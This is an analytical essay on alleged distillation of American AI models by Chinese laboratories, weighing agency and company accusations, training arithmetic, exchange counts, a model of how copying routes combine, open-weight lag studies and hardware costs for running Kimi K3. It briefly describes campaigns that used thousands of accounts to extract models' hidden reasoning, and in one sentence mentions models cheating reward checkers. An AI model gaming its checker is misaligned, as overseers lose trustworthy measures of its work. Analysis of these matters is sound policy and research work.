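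In April the White House's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, made similar accusations in a memo, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. In June Anthropic accused Alibaba too. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American policy group SCSP, puts the alleged activity at 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June.

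Three more disclosures followed in September. On 8 September, three US security agencies published a joint advisory against six companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai (also called Zhipu). Anthropic then named seven laboratories in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026). The table shows Anthropic's counts of exchanges in both reports. Most of these counts are lower bounds.

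| Laboratory | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | 151 million | May to July |
| Moonshot | 3.4 million | 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu | – | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – |
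| SenseTime | – | No count | – |

On 30 September OpenAI reported a campaign to extract its models' hidden reasoning. The company saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July, and 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when it shut the operation down. OpenAI blamed people working for Moonshot for a "core cluster" of the activity. Johnson (2026) notes in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI gave no technical evidence for this.

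Chinese replies have mostly attacked the accusers' motives. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, a report for the state-run Global Times, quote Tian Feng, formerly of SenseTime's research institute. He called distillation a widely used technique and the accusations an attempt to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic accused SenseTime itself three months after the report. Alibaba had not answered the newspaper's request for comment. Researchers at Fudan University (2026) argued that the White House wants to keep access to frontier AI, and the competition around it, in line with American interests. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that by mid-September China was threatening "countermeasures" if the US tried to constrain Chinese models.

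Tian is right that the technique is standard. SCSP, which is worried about the practice, agrees and objects only to doing it by deception. But whether a laboratory had permission does not affect how much its model learns from the text.

### Whether American models taught R1

The security agencies make the strongest claim about training. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) describes distillation as the "core" of the companies' development strategy. The agencies infer this from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns. They don't say what share of any model's training data came from American models, or how any model performed without that data.

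They are more specific about DeepSeek, which they say distilled 12 American models between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025, so comparing those dates with the release dates of the alleged teachers is a simple test of the claim.

| Release date | Models on the agencies' list |
|---|---|
| Before R1 | GPT-4 (March 2023), GPT-4o (May 2024) |
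| February to May 2025 | Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview, Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview, Claude Sonnet 4 |
| July to September 2025 | Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| Unclear | "GPT-4 Mini", "GPT-4 Nano" |

OpenAI has not released models under the last two names. The first of these may mean GPT-4o mini, from July 2024, but OpenAI had no "nano" model until April 2025. So at most three of the 12 could have been used to train the original R1. Three others (Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August and September, which is late even for the agencies' "mid-2025". DeepSeek kept updating both models during 2025, and the list may well be accurate for those later versions, but it can't explain the R1 released in January.

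The three possible early teachers also don't reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o1, the obvious model to copy, does, but it isn't on the list. The agencies say DeepSeek took skills such as legal work, creative writing, question answering and acting as an assistant. They don't mention mathematics, the subject that made R1 famous.

The agencies also call DeepSeek's widely quoted training cost of $5.6 million misleading because it leaves out the cost of distilled data. The figure is misleading as a development cost, since it covers only V3's training and excludes earlier experiments. But the agencies don't estimate the cost of the distilled data, so their advisory doesn't show whether including it would change the total much.

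DeepSeek says in its paper that it did not deliberately use OpenAI's answers in the final phase of base training, though some were in the web pages it trained on. It also told the paper's reviewers at *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, *Scientific American* reported in September 2025. One reviewer, Lewis Tunstall of Hugging Face, said he couldn't be completely sure of this, but he thought other laboratories' reproductions showed that DeepSeek's method was probably good enough without such examples.

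R1-Zero is better evidence than the denial, since it nearly matched R1 on the AIME without any fine-tuning. If answers from American models got into R1's fine-tuning data, they probably added little in mathematics. They could have helped more with writing and general conversation, which R1-Zero did badly and the agencies listed among the skills. This argument relies on DeepSeek's description of its base model's training data, because outsiders cannot inspect the data. DeepSeek's more modest results with Qwen2-Math, a model older than o1, give some independent support.

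### What a teacher's answers do in training

Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, and Beren Millidge, of the AI company Zyphra, both build models and think people overrate distillation. Zyphra itself trains on other models' outputs. Both say that a laboratory uses a teacher's answers mainly near the start of the process, in fine-tuning or late in base training, to get the model reasoning sensibly. Most of the later improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which the model must produce its own attempts. Generating those attempts takes most of the compute, and another model's text can't replace them.

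The arithmetic of GRPO shows what the early help is worth. Suppose a model solves a typical problem on 2% of its attempts, and makes 16 attempts at each problem, as R1-Zero did. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%,

so on 72% of the problems every attempt fails and the model learns nothing. If the laboratory first fine-tunes the model on a teacher's solutions and raises its success rate to 20%, the chance becomes

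1 − 0.8¹⁶ ≈ 97%.

The first rounds of reinforcement learning now yield useful comparisons on more than three times as many problems. This saves compute, but the laboratory could also have reached the same point without the teacher. Millidge points out that a laboratory can sample many attempts from its own model, keep the correct ones, fine-tune on those and repeat. With 100 attempts per problem, the model that succeeds on 2% of attempts finds at least one correct solution 87% of the time. This method wastes compute, and it fails if the model never succeeds.

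Millidge adds that building enough varied tasks, checking answers reliably and stopping the model from cheating the checker are harder than getting a first success, which rarely holds a laboratory back. He cites R1-Zero as proof that a model can learn to reason without a teacher. He also mentions a recent Microsoft model whose developers tried to do the same, though he doubts they removed every reasoning trace from its training data, since such text is now common online.

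If American companies managed to cut off access to their models, Chinese laboratories could pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning instead. Millidge notes that American laboratories already spend billions of dollars on this, and that China has plenty of suitable experts. Laboratories prefer to use models, which are far cheaper and easier to manage than people. On this view, losing access to model outputs would make Chinese laboratories' work more expensive and difficult but would not stop it.

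Training on a closed model's outputs is also less effective because these models usually return text without the probabilities assigned to each possible next token. In Alibaba's tests for Qwen3, a small model trained on a teacher's text scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME, and further training against the teacher's probabilities raised this to 74.4%.

### Where closed models still help

Even if the sceptics are right, outputs could still matter a good deal. Lambert, himself a sceptic, thinks they are very useful when a laboratory moves into a new domain. His example is CritPt, a benchmark of research-level physics on which American models are far ahead. A few thousand good solutions from a stronger model could enable a model that solves none of the problems to start solving some.

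In February 2026, Interconnects considered Claude an unusually good teacher for agent tasks, in which a model uses software tools over many steps, because no other model handled them quite as well. It expected this advantage to fade within months as other models caught up. Anthropic reports that all three laboratories it accused that month targeted Claude's best capabilities, and that Moonshot and MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use.

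Closed models can also help with reinforcement learning, even though they can't supply the attempts. According to Anthropic, DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a list of criteria, Zhipu had it write tasks and implement tests, and Alibaba used it to help build training environments. These are among the jobs Millidge considers the real bottleneck. Lambert doubts this helped DeepSeek much, because the samples were few and such graders are unreliable. He also thinks the most expensive models cost too much to use this way. But he was judging DeepSeek by the 150,000 exchanges reported in February, and Anthropic has since reported far larger numbers.

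Some of this is closer to ordinary programming help than to distillation. A laboratory can ask Claude to write its training software without training the new model on any of Claude's answers. This help may still speed up the laboratory's work, perhaps more than training on Claude's answers does.

Model outputs are especially attractive to a company that has money but can't buy enough chips. Each answer it buys is computed on someone else's hardware, and Interconnects describes distillation as a shortcut to more compute for anyone. Anthropic, which supports US limits on chip exports, argues that distillation makes these limits look ineffective because people mistake copied capabilities for Chinese innovation. Just Security, a law and policy site, also considers it clear that engineering alone did not produce China's apparent efficiency. That is probably true, but it would be true whether distillation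 contributed a lot or only a little.

Anthropic's only direct evidence of the effect comes from its own research, in which it says distillation produced "significant uplift" in coding, reasoning and agent tasks, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese laboratories collected. It also found that a distilled model could become more capable in dangerous areas of biology and cybersecurity even when the copied exchanges contained little about them. This would contradict the 2023 finding that imitation works mainly for the task being copied. But Anthropic's report omits the base model's name and its scores before and after distillation, so readers can't tell how large the uplift was.

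### Why exchange counts say little

An exchange can be a one-line answer or a long piece of programming work. Interconnects assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange and estimated that Moonshot and MiniMax had collected 150 to 400 billion tokens by February. That would be far more than the 20 billion or so used to fine-tune Olmo 3, an open model that Lambert helped build. At 1,000 tokens per exchange, however, the same 16 million exchanges would contain only 16 billion tokens.

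Small counts are just as hard to interpret. Interconnects dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but at the length per exchange it assumed, they would contain 1.5 to 3.75 billion tokens, compared with 4.3 billion in all the examples used to fine-tune R1. The dismissal may still be right, because some of the exchanges were for grading and others for writing acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions. But the number alone doesn't justify it, because Muennighoff and colleagues had shown in 2025 how much a strong base model could improve with 1,000 well-chosen examples.

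Not all the exchanges supplied training data. Anthropic says that Moonshot and DeepSeek passed some of their own customers' requests to Claude and showed the customers its answers. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 requests this way in one ten-day period and kept at least some of the results for training. Zhipu used most of its exchanges over ten days in June to clean up text it had already collected. The counts can also be too low, because they leave out text that a laboratory buys from someone else. Anthropic says SenseTime bought such text but gives no count.

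Comparing the companies' totals is misleading too, because they cover different periods. Alibaba's total is more than 12 times DeepSeek's, but it covers three months instead of two weeks. Alibaba averaged about 1.6 million exchanges a day and DeepSeek about 860,000. Alibaba's June figure can't be added to the September one, since the two periods overlap. The 80-fold rise in DeepSeek's count between the two reports could reflect heavier use, better detection, the forwarded customer requests or all of these.

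A long list of teachers, like a large count, doesn't show how much their outputs improved the student. The agencies' list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI released for anyone to use. It also includes Claude Fable 5, which the agencies say provided significant data for Kimi K3. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably came out too late to have influenced K3 as a teacher. Even if the agencies are right, training on a model's answers doesn't necessarily improve the result. Guha and colleagues got worse students from some strong teachers than from weaker ones.

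### What would measure the effect

The capability gap between American and Chinese models doesn't closely follow the alleged distillation campaigns. By SCSP's approximate readings from a chart of Epoch AI's capability index, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. According to the US agencies, DeepSeek was distilling American models during most of the period when the gap was growing, and Moonshot had joined in. The gap might have grown more without the copying. SCSP warns that the chart can't separate the effect of distillation from the laboratories' own progress.

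ByteDance may offer a better comparison. Its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rival models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). Anthropic has not accused the company in either report. By May 2025 ByteDance nevertheless had a reasoning model that scored higher than R1 on the AIME. This suggests that a well-funded laboratory can do without closed teachers, at least in mathematics. It doesn't show how much the ban held ByteDance back, because the company is much richer than most of those accused, and nobody has published how it would have done with the extra data.

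Researchers could learn how much training on closed models' outputs matters by tracking laboratories that lose access to them. Suppose American companies blocked one laboratory in July and another in November. If the first then fell behind in coding, where it had trained on the outputs, but not in subjects where it hadn't, the outputs were probably important. The effect might take months to appear, since the laboratory would still have the text it had already collected and could turn to open-weight teachers. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* (2026) notes that none of the disclosures measure distillation's role in China's AI sector as a whole.

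A controlled experiment would give much clearer evidence. A laboratory would fine-tune three copies of one base model, the first on a closed model's answers, the second on answers from the best open-weight model, and the third on the base model's own correct attempts. It would then give all three the same amount of reinforcement learning and test them on subjects inside and outside the copied data. The difference between the first two copies would show what access to closed models adds now that good open teachers exist. If that difference shrank during reinforcement learning, Lambert and Millidge would be right that the early help matters less in the end.

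The accused laboratories could run this test, but they have little reason to publish the results. Anthropic could do so more easily, since it has already run its own distillation experiments and knows roughly how many exchanges each company collected.

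## How the routes combine, and how much each saves

An actor that wants a rival's capability can usually try several routes at once and use whichever succeeds first. The delay from closing one route therefore depends on which others stay open. Commey models this by giving each route a constant rate, λ, in successes per year. An actor with only one route waits 1/λ years on average, so a rate of 0.5 means two years. Because the rate is constant, the chance of success in the coming month stays the same however long the actor has been trying.

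### When the rates add

If the routes are independent, the actor's waiting time T is the shortest of the separate waiting times, and the rates add:

T = min(T₁, T₂, …), with an average of 1 / (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)

Suppose a company would succeed at a rate of 0.5 a year by working from the published method, 1.0 by training on the leading model's outputs, and 1.5 by waiting for another rival to publish the weights of a comparable model. These round numbers are only illustrative, because nobody has measured such rates.

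| Open routes | Combined rate per year | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| Method, outputs and a rival's weights | 3.0 | 4 months |
| Method and a rival's weights | 2.0 | 6 months |
| Method and outputs | 1.5 | 8 months |
| Method only | 0.5 | 24 months |

Blocking access to the outputs delays the company by 2 months if it can expect a rival's weights and by 16 months if it can't, although the outputs are equally useful in both cases. While all the other routes are open, losing the published method would lengthen the wait only from 4 months to 4.8. If the method is the only route left, the company gets the capability in two years, and losing the method would mean it never gets it.

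So how much time a route saves depends on which other routes are open. If American companies stopped Chinese laboratories from training on their models' answers, the delay would probably be short as long as somebody kept releasing good open weights, but it could be much longer if those releases stopped.

Within a single route, the slowest requirement determines when work can start. A team rebuilding a model from its paper needs chips, data and engineers before it can begin. If these take 10, 4 and 3 months to arrange, the team waits 10 months. A better description of the data might cut the 4 months to 1, but the team would still wait 10. The time for the training run is then added to this wait. Cottier's finding that compute was the main obstacle to matching GPT-3 is consistent with this, because a more detailed paper would not have supplied the chips.

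Chance lengthens the wait when a team needs two things, because the team has to wait for whichever comes last. If each takes six months on average, and they arrive independently with a chance that stays constant over time, the average wait for both is nine months.

### Where the independence assumption fails

The routes share inputs. Training on a model's outputs requires a base model, and most copiers use one with open weights. If every developer stopped publishing weights, and having to train a base model first slowed the company's outputs route in the example from 1.0 to 0.25, the combined rate would be 0.75. The average wait would be 16 months, twice the wait shown in the table for a company with only the method and outputs.

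A single event can also affect several routes at once. A chip shortage, for example, slows training, whether the developer is working from a paper or from outputs. Commey acknowledges that the model leaves out such shocks, as well as competition between actors for scarce inputs.

Constant rates are unrealistic too. A combined rate of 3 gives the company a 22% chance of success in the first month, but a company can't finish that soon if its training run takes three months. Over longer periods, the method route speeds up because training gets cheaper. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. At that pace, a $60 million training run would cost $10 million a year later and $1.7 million the year after that.

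People also act on what they expect. A company that thinks it will get free weights next month is unlikely to spend millions on a replication in the meantime, and if the weights never appear, it has to start from the beginning. The model still helps show why the same restriction can matter a great deal in one year and very little in another, but its estimates in months are only as accurate as the rates used.

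### Competing with a tenth of the compute

In April 2026, Epoch AI compared three ways for a lab to keep up with rivals that have ten times its compute: inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods, and training on the leaders' outputs. The tenfold gap was realistic, since Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined.

A technique that doubles every laboratory's training efficiency leaves a tenfold gap between two laboratories unchanged. The comparison is therefore about which route helps the poorer laboratory more than the richer one.

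Inventing better methods probably doesn't help laboratories with fewer chips catch up. A shortage of chips pushes laboratories such as DeepSeek to be efficient and take risks, but testing ideas also takes compute, and AI laboratories use more of it on experiments than on final training runs. Some inventions, including the transformer, also save more compute at larger scales, which favours whoever has the most chips. Richer laboratories can also pay researchers more. According to Epoch AI, junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living.

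Copying methods looks more promising, and reasoning models are the best example. Several laboratories followed o1 within months, some with several times less training compute. Epoch AI repeats a rumour that Anthropic had reasoning models working about two weeks after OpenAI announced o1.

If the rumour is true, it also shows that this route is a weak way to catch up, because Anthropic had plenty of compute. Rich laboratories also read the literature and hire researchers, and an open competitor's methods are the easiest of all to copy. Laboratories that copy still need to run experiments, and MiniMax and Zhipu still use much more compute on those than on their final runs. As a rough guide to the size of such effects, Epoch AI cites an economics paper which found that a firm's market value rises by 2 to 3% when other firms with similar technology raise their research spending by 10%. That benefit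 is real, but far too small to make up for a tenfold disadvantage.

Training on outputs comes out best, on evidence that Epoch AI itself calls patchy:

- The Qwen models that DeepSeek trained on R1's reasoning reached their science scores with several times less base-training compute than they would otherwise have needed. For mathematics the saving was a factor of a hundred or more.
- Olmo 3 beat the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Its developers made other improvements as well, so six is an upper limit on what distillation contributed.
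- OpenAI's "mini" models plausibly have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. People preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, although the small models do quite a bit worse on some tests.

The results for mathematics and science differ hugely in the first case, so it would be unwise to rely on any one benchmark. The other two cases cover more subjects, but one measures a saving in data and the other a saving in parameters, and neither converts neatly into compute. From these three cases, Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can save several-fold in compute while keeping about 95% of the teacher's performance across a broad range of tasks. Savings can be much larger for a laboratory that cares about only one subject.

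DeepSeek fine-tuned its small models on text from R1, although Epoch AI's essay describes them as having learned from R1's full probabilities. The models are therefore better evidence about copying through an API than the essay implies. OpenAI's mini models are weaker evidence about what an outsider could copy, because OpenAI can use whatever its own models compute internally.

A several-fold saving is less than a tenfold one, and there are reasons to expect a smaller saving in practice. Small models can't retain everything a large teacher model has learned, and they tend to perform better on benchmarks than in use. The leaders can keep their best models to themselves or sell them only to chosen customers. A laboratory still has to do its own reinforcement learning.

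A rough calculation turns these savings into time. Suppose a laboratory has a tenth of the leader's compute but otherwise trains just as efficiently. If the compute needed falls sixfold a year, the laboratory can match the leader's current model after

ln 10 / ln 6 ≈ 1.3 years,

or about 15 months. If distillation saves a factor of four, which is one reading of "several-fold", the remaining gap is 2.5-fold and takes about 6 months to close. Distillation would then be worth about nine months. This is a loose estimate. Part of the yearly fall in compute may itself come from training on other models' outputs, in which case the calculation counts the same saving twice.

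### How far open weights lag behind

From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI. For each day in that period, its researchers took the open model with the highest score on Epoch's capability index and found the most recent date when the leading closed model was not clearly better. Because the scores are uncertain, they recalculated them many times from random samples of the benchmark results, and an open model had to win in only 5% of the recalculations to count as having caught up. If they had required a higher score outright, the lag would have been six months.

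The same team had found an average of three months for January 2023 to October 2025. It warns that both figures may be too low, because open models tend to do worse on private benchmarks and closed developers don't always release their best models.

Other studies measured narrower abilities. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) used METR's data on how long a task a model can complete. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* gives separate results for short cybersecurity tasks and simulated attacks on whole networks. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* used a cybersecurity version of Epoch's index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a test of reasoning about photos of IKEA furniture during assembly. The newest comparison, Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, is dated 3 December 2026.

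| Source | Test and open model | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | General index, best open model each day | 4 months |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI | Short cybersecurity tasks, GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks, GLM-5.2 | Just under 7 months |
| Barry | Cybersecurity index, GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Furniture assembly | About 7 months |
| Raschka | Frontier scores, Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
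| Raschka | Frontier scores, Amazon Ergo | 177 days |

All of these measure how long ago the leaders had the ability that the follower has now. A developer deciding whether to withhold a model needs to know how long its own lead will last, which can be very different. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 (2026) put Moonshot's Kimi K3 about 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's index. The lag was under two months on another popular index, which gives more weight to agent tasks and short programming problems. But by extending the trend, scaling01 predicted that Moonshot would take about eight and a half months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, launched in April.

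Cloutier, Kan and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that followers are getting faster. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match each era's first leading closed model. They report that this time has halved with every era. In the reasoning era, an updated R1 matched o1-preview after 8.5 months. In the current era of agents, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months, and GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 after 6 months.

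Three eras are too few to establish a trend, and the 6-month case isn't close to a halving. The authors chose the benchmarks for each era. They measure against the first closed model of an era, so an open model can catch up with that model while the leading models are already well ahead.

Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, shows that the measured gap between open models and the frontier depends heavily on the choice of test. In June, he extended the trend on one index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. When he repeated the analysis on 18 benchmarks, the average lag had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was still three months behind by Raschka's count.

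### Why the lags can't be divided among the routes

It would be convenient to say that two of the four months come from papers and one from distillation, but the data can't support anything like that. In Commey's model, an average wait of four months implies a combined rate of 3 a year. Rates of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5 add up to 3, and so do 2.5, 0.4 and 0.1. The total is the same whether the method matters least or most. (That the worked example gives the same four months as Epoch's measurement is a coincidence.)

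Real lags also reflect factors unrelated to copying. If OpenAI holds back a finished model for two months of safety testing, the measured gap shrinks even though no follower has learned anything. The gap also shrinks if followers train specifically for popular benchmarks. scaling01 lists both as possible reasons for the recent catch-up, along with distillation and the general advantage of going second, but can't say how much each contributed. Working out how much each route shortens the lag would require cases where one route was closed and the others stayed open, but the developers of the main open models have generally had access to all of them.

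### Laboratories, universities and individuals

A release most helps those who would otherwise have waited longest. In Commey's model, the probability that an actor still lacks the capability after t years is e^(−λt), which is also the share of the release's benefit at that point that the actor would not otherwise have had. After one year, this is 5% for a company with the combined rate of λ = 3 and 61% for a university group that has only the method route, with λ = 0.5. If the released model is equally useful to both, the university group's added benefit at that point is about twelve times the company's.

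**A rival laboratory** has chips, engineers and its own base model. It can use a published method within weeks if the method applies to a late stage of training, and it can afford to buy outputs by the billion tokens. Weights released by others are useful to it mostly as free teacher models. The largest part of its delay may be the time needed for its own training run, which no release eliminates.

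A university group usually has to start from someone else's open weights. DeepSeek's comparison on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model suggests that the quickest way to improve them is to train them on a stronger model's outputs.

Such a group gains much more from a fully open release. For example, *K2-Horizon* (November 2026) lists the weights of six models with between 0.9 and 375 billion parameters, 380 saved versions from different points in training, 21.6 terabytes of training data, and the code for every step. A researcher can take a version from halfway through training, change one thing and continue from there, without paying for the first half. Releases like this are still rare, and Mozilla found no full data recipe in any of the 16 notable open releases it checked in August 2026.

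**An individual** mostly wants to run a model, and for that weights are far more useful than a paper. In an August 2025 article preserved by Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI calculated that one gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 could run models as good as the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. The true delay may be longer, because developers of small models often tune them for particular benchmarks. Even 6 months is longer than the three-month delay Epoch found for open models of any size at about that time, because somebody first has to fit the capability into a smaller model.

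### Kimi K3 and the cost of free weights

The largest open models are far too big for an individual to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3 has about 2.8 trillion parameters, and its files take up 1.56 terabytes, according to AMD (2026). Holding them in memory would take about 49 gaming cards with 32 gigabytes each. That size already includes most of the easy saving, because Moonshot stores most of the weights in 4 bits each, the method that put LLaMA on phones in 2023.

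K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning much of its network is divided into blocks called experts. For each token it uses only 16 of its 896 experts, or about 103 billion parameters in all. This greatly reduces the computation but not the memory needed for fast use, because the next token may need different experts and the hardware has to keep all of them ready.

| Set-up | Chips | What it was for |
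|---|---|---|
| AMD's test | 8 MI355X | Loading the model and checking that it gives correct answers |
| A user's report, *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* | 16 H200, in two servers | A working installation on older Nvidia chips |
| Moonshot's recommendation | 64 or more | Efficient service |

AMD's smaller set-up works because each of its chips has 288 gigabytes of memory, about twice as much as an H200. AMD tested it on 1,319 primary-school arithmetic problems and made no claims about speed. The test limited K3 to about 16,000 tokens, although it can handle a million.

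At the early-2025 prices Solaiman and colleagues give, the user's 16 chips would cost $400,000 to $600,000, and 64 would cost $1.6 million to $2.4 million. A laboratory that trains its own models already has this hardware. A university might have it but would have to share it among many projects.

Most people who want K3's answers can pay for them. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026) gives a price of $15 per million output tokens, and other companies can host the model now that the weights are public. But a hospital that can't send its records to an outside company, or a researcher who wants to change the weights, still needs the chips.
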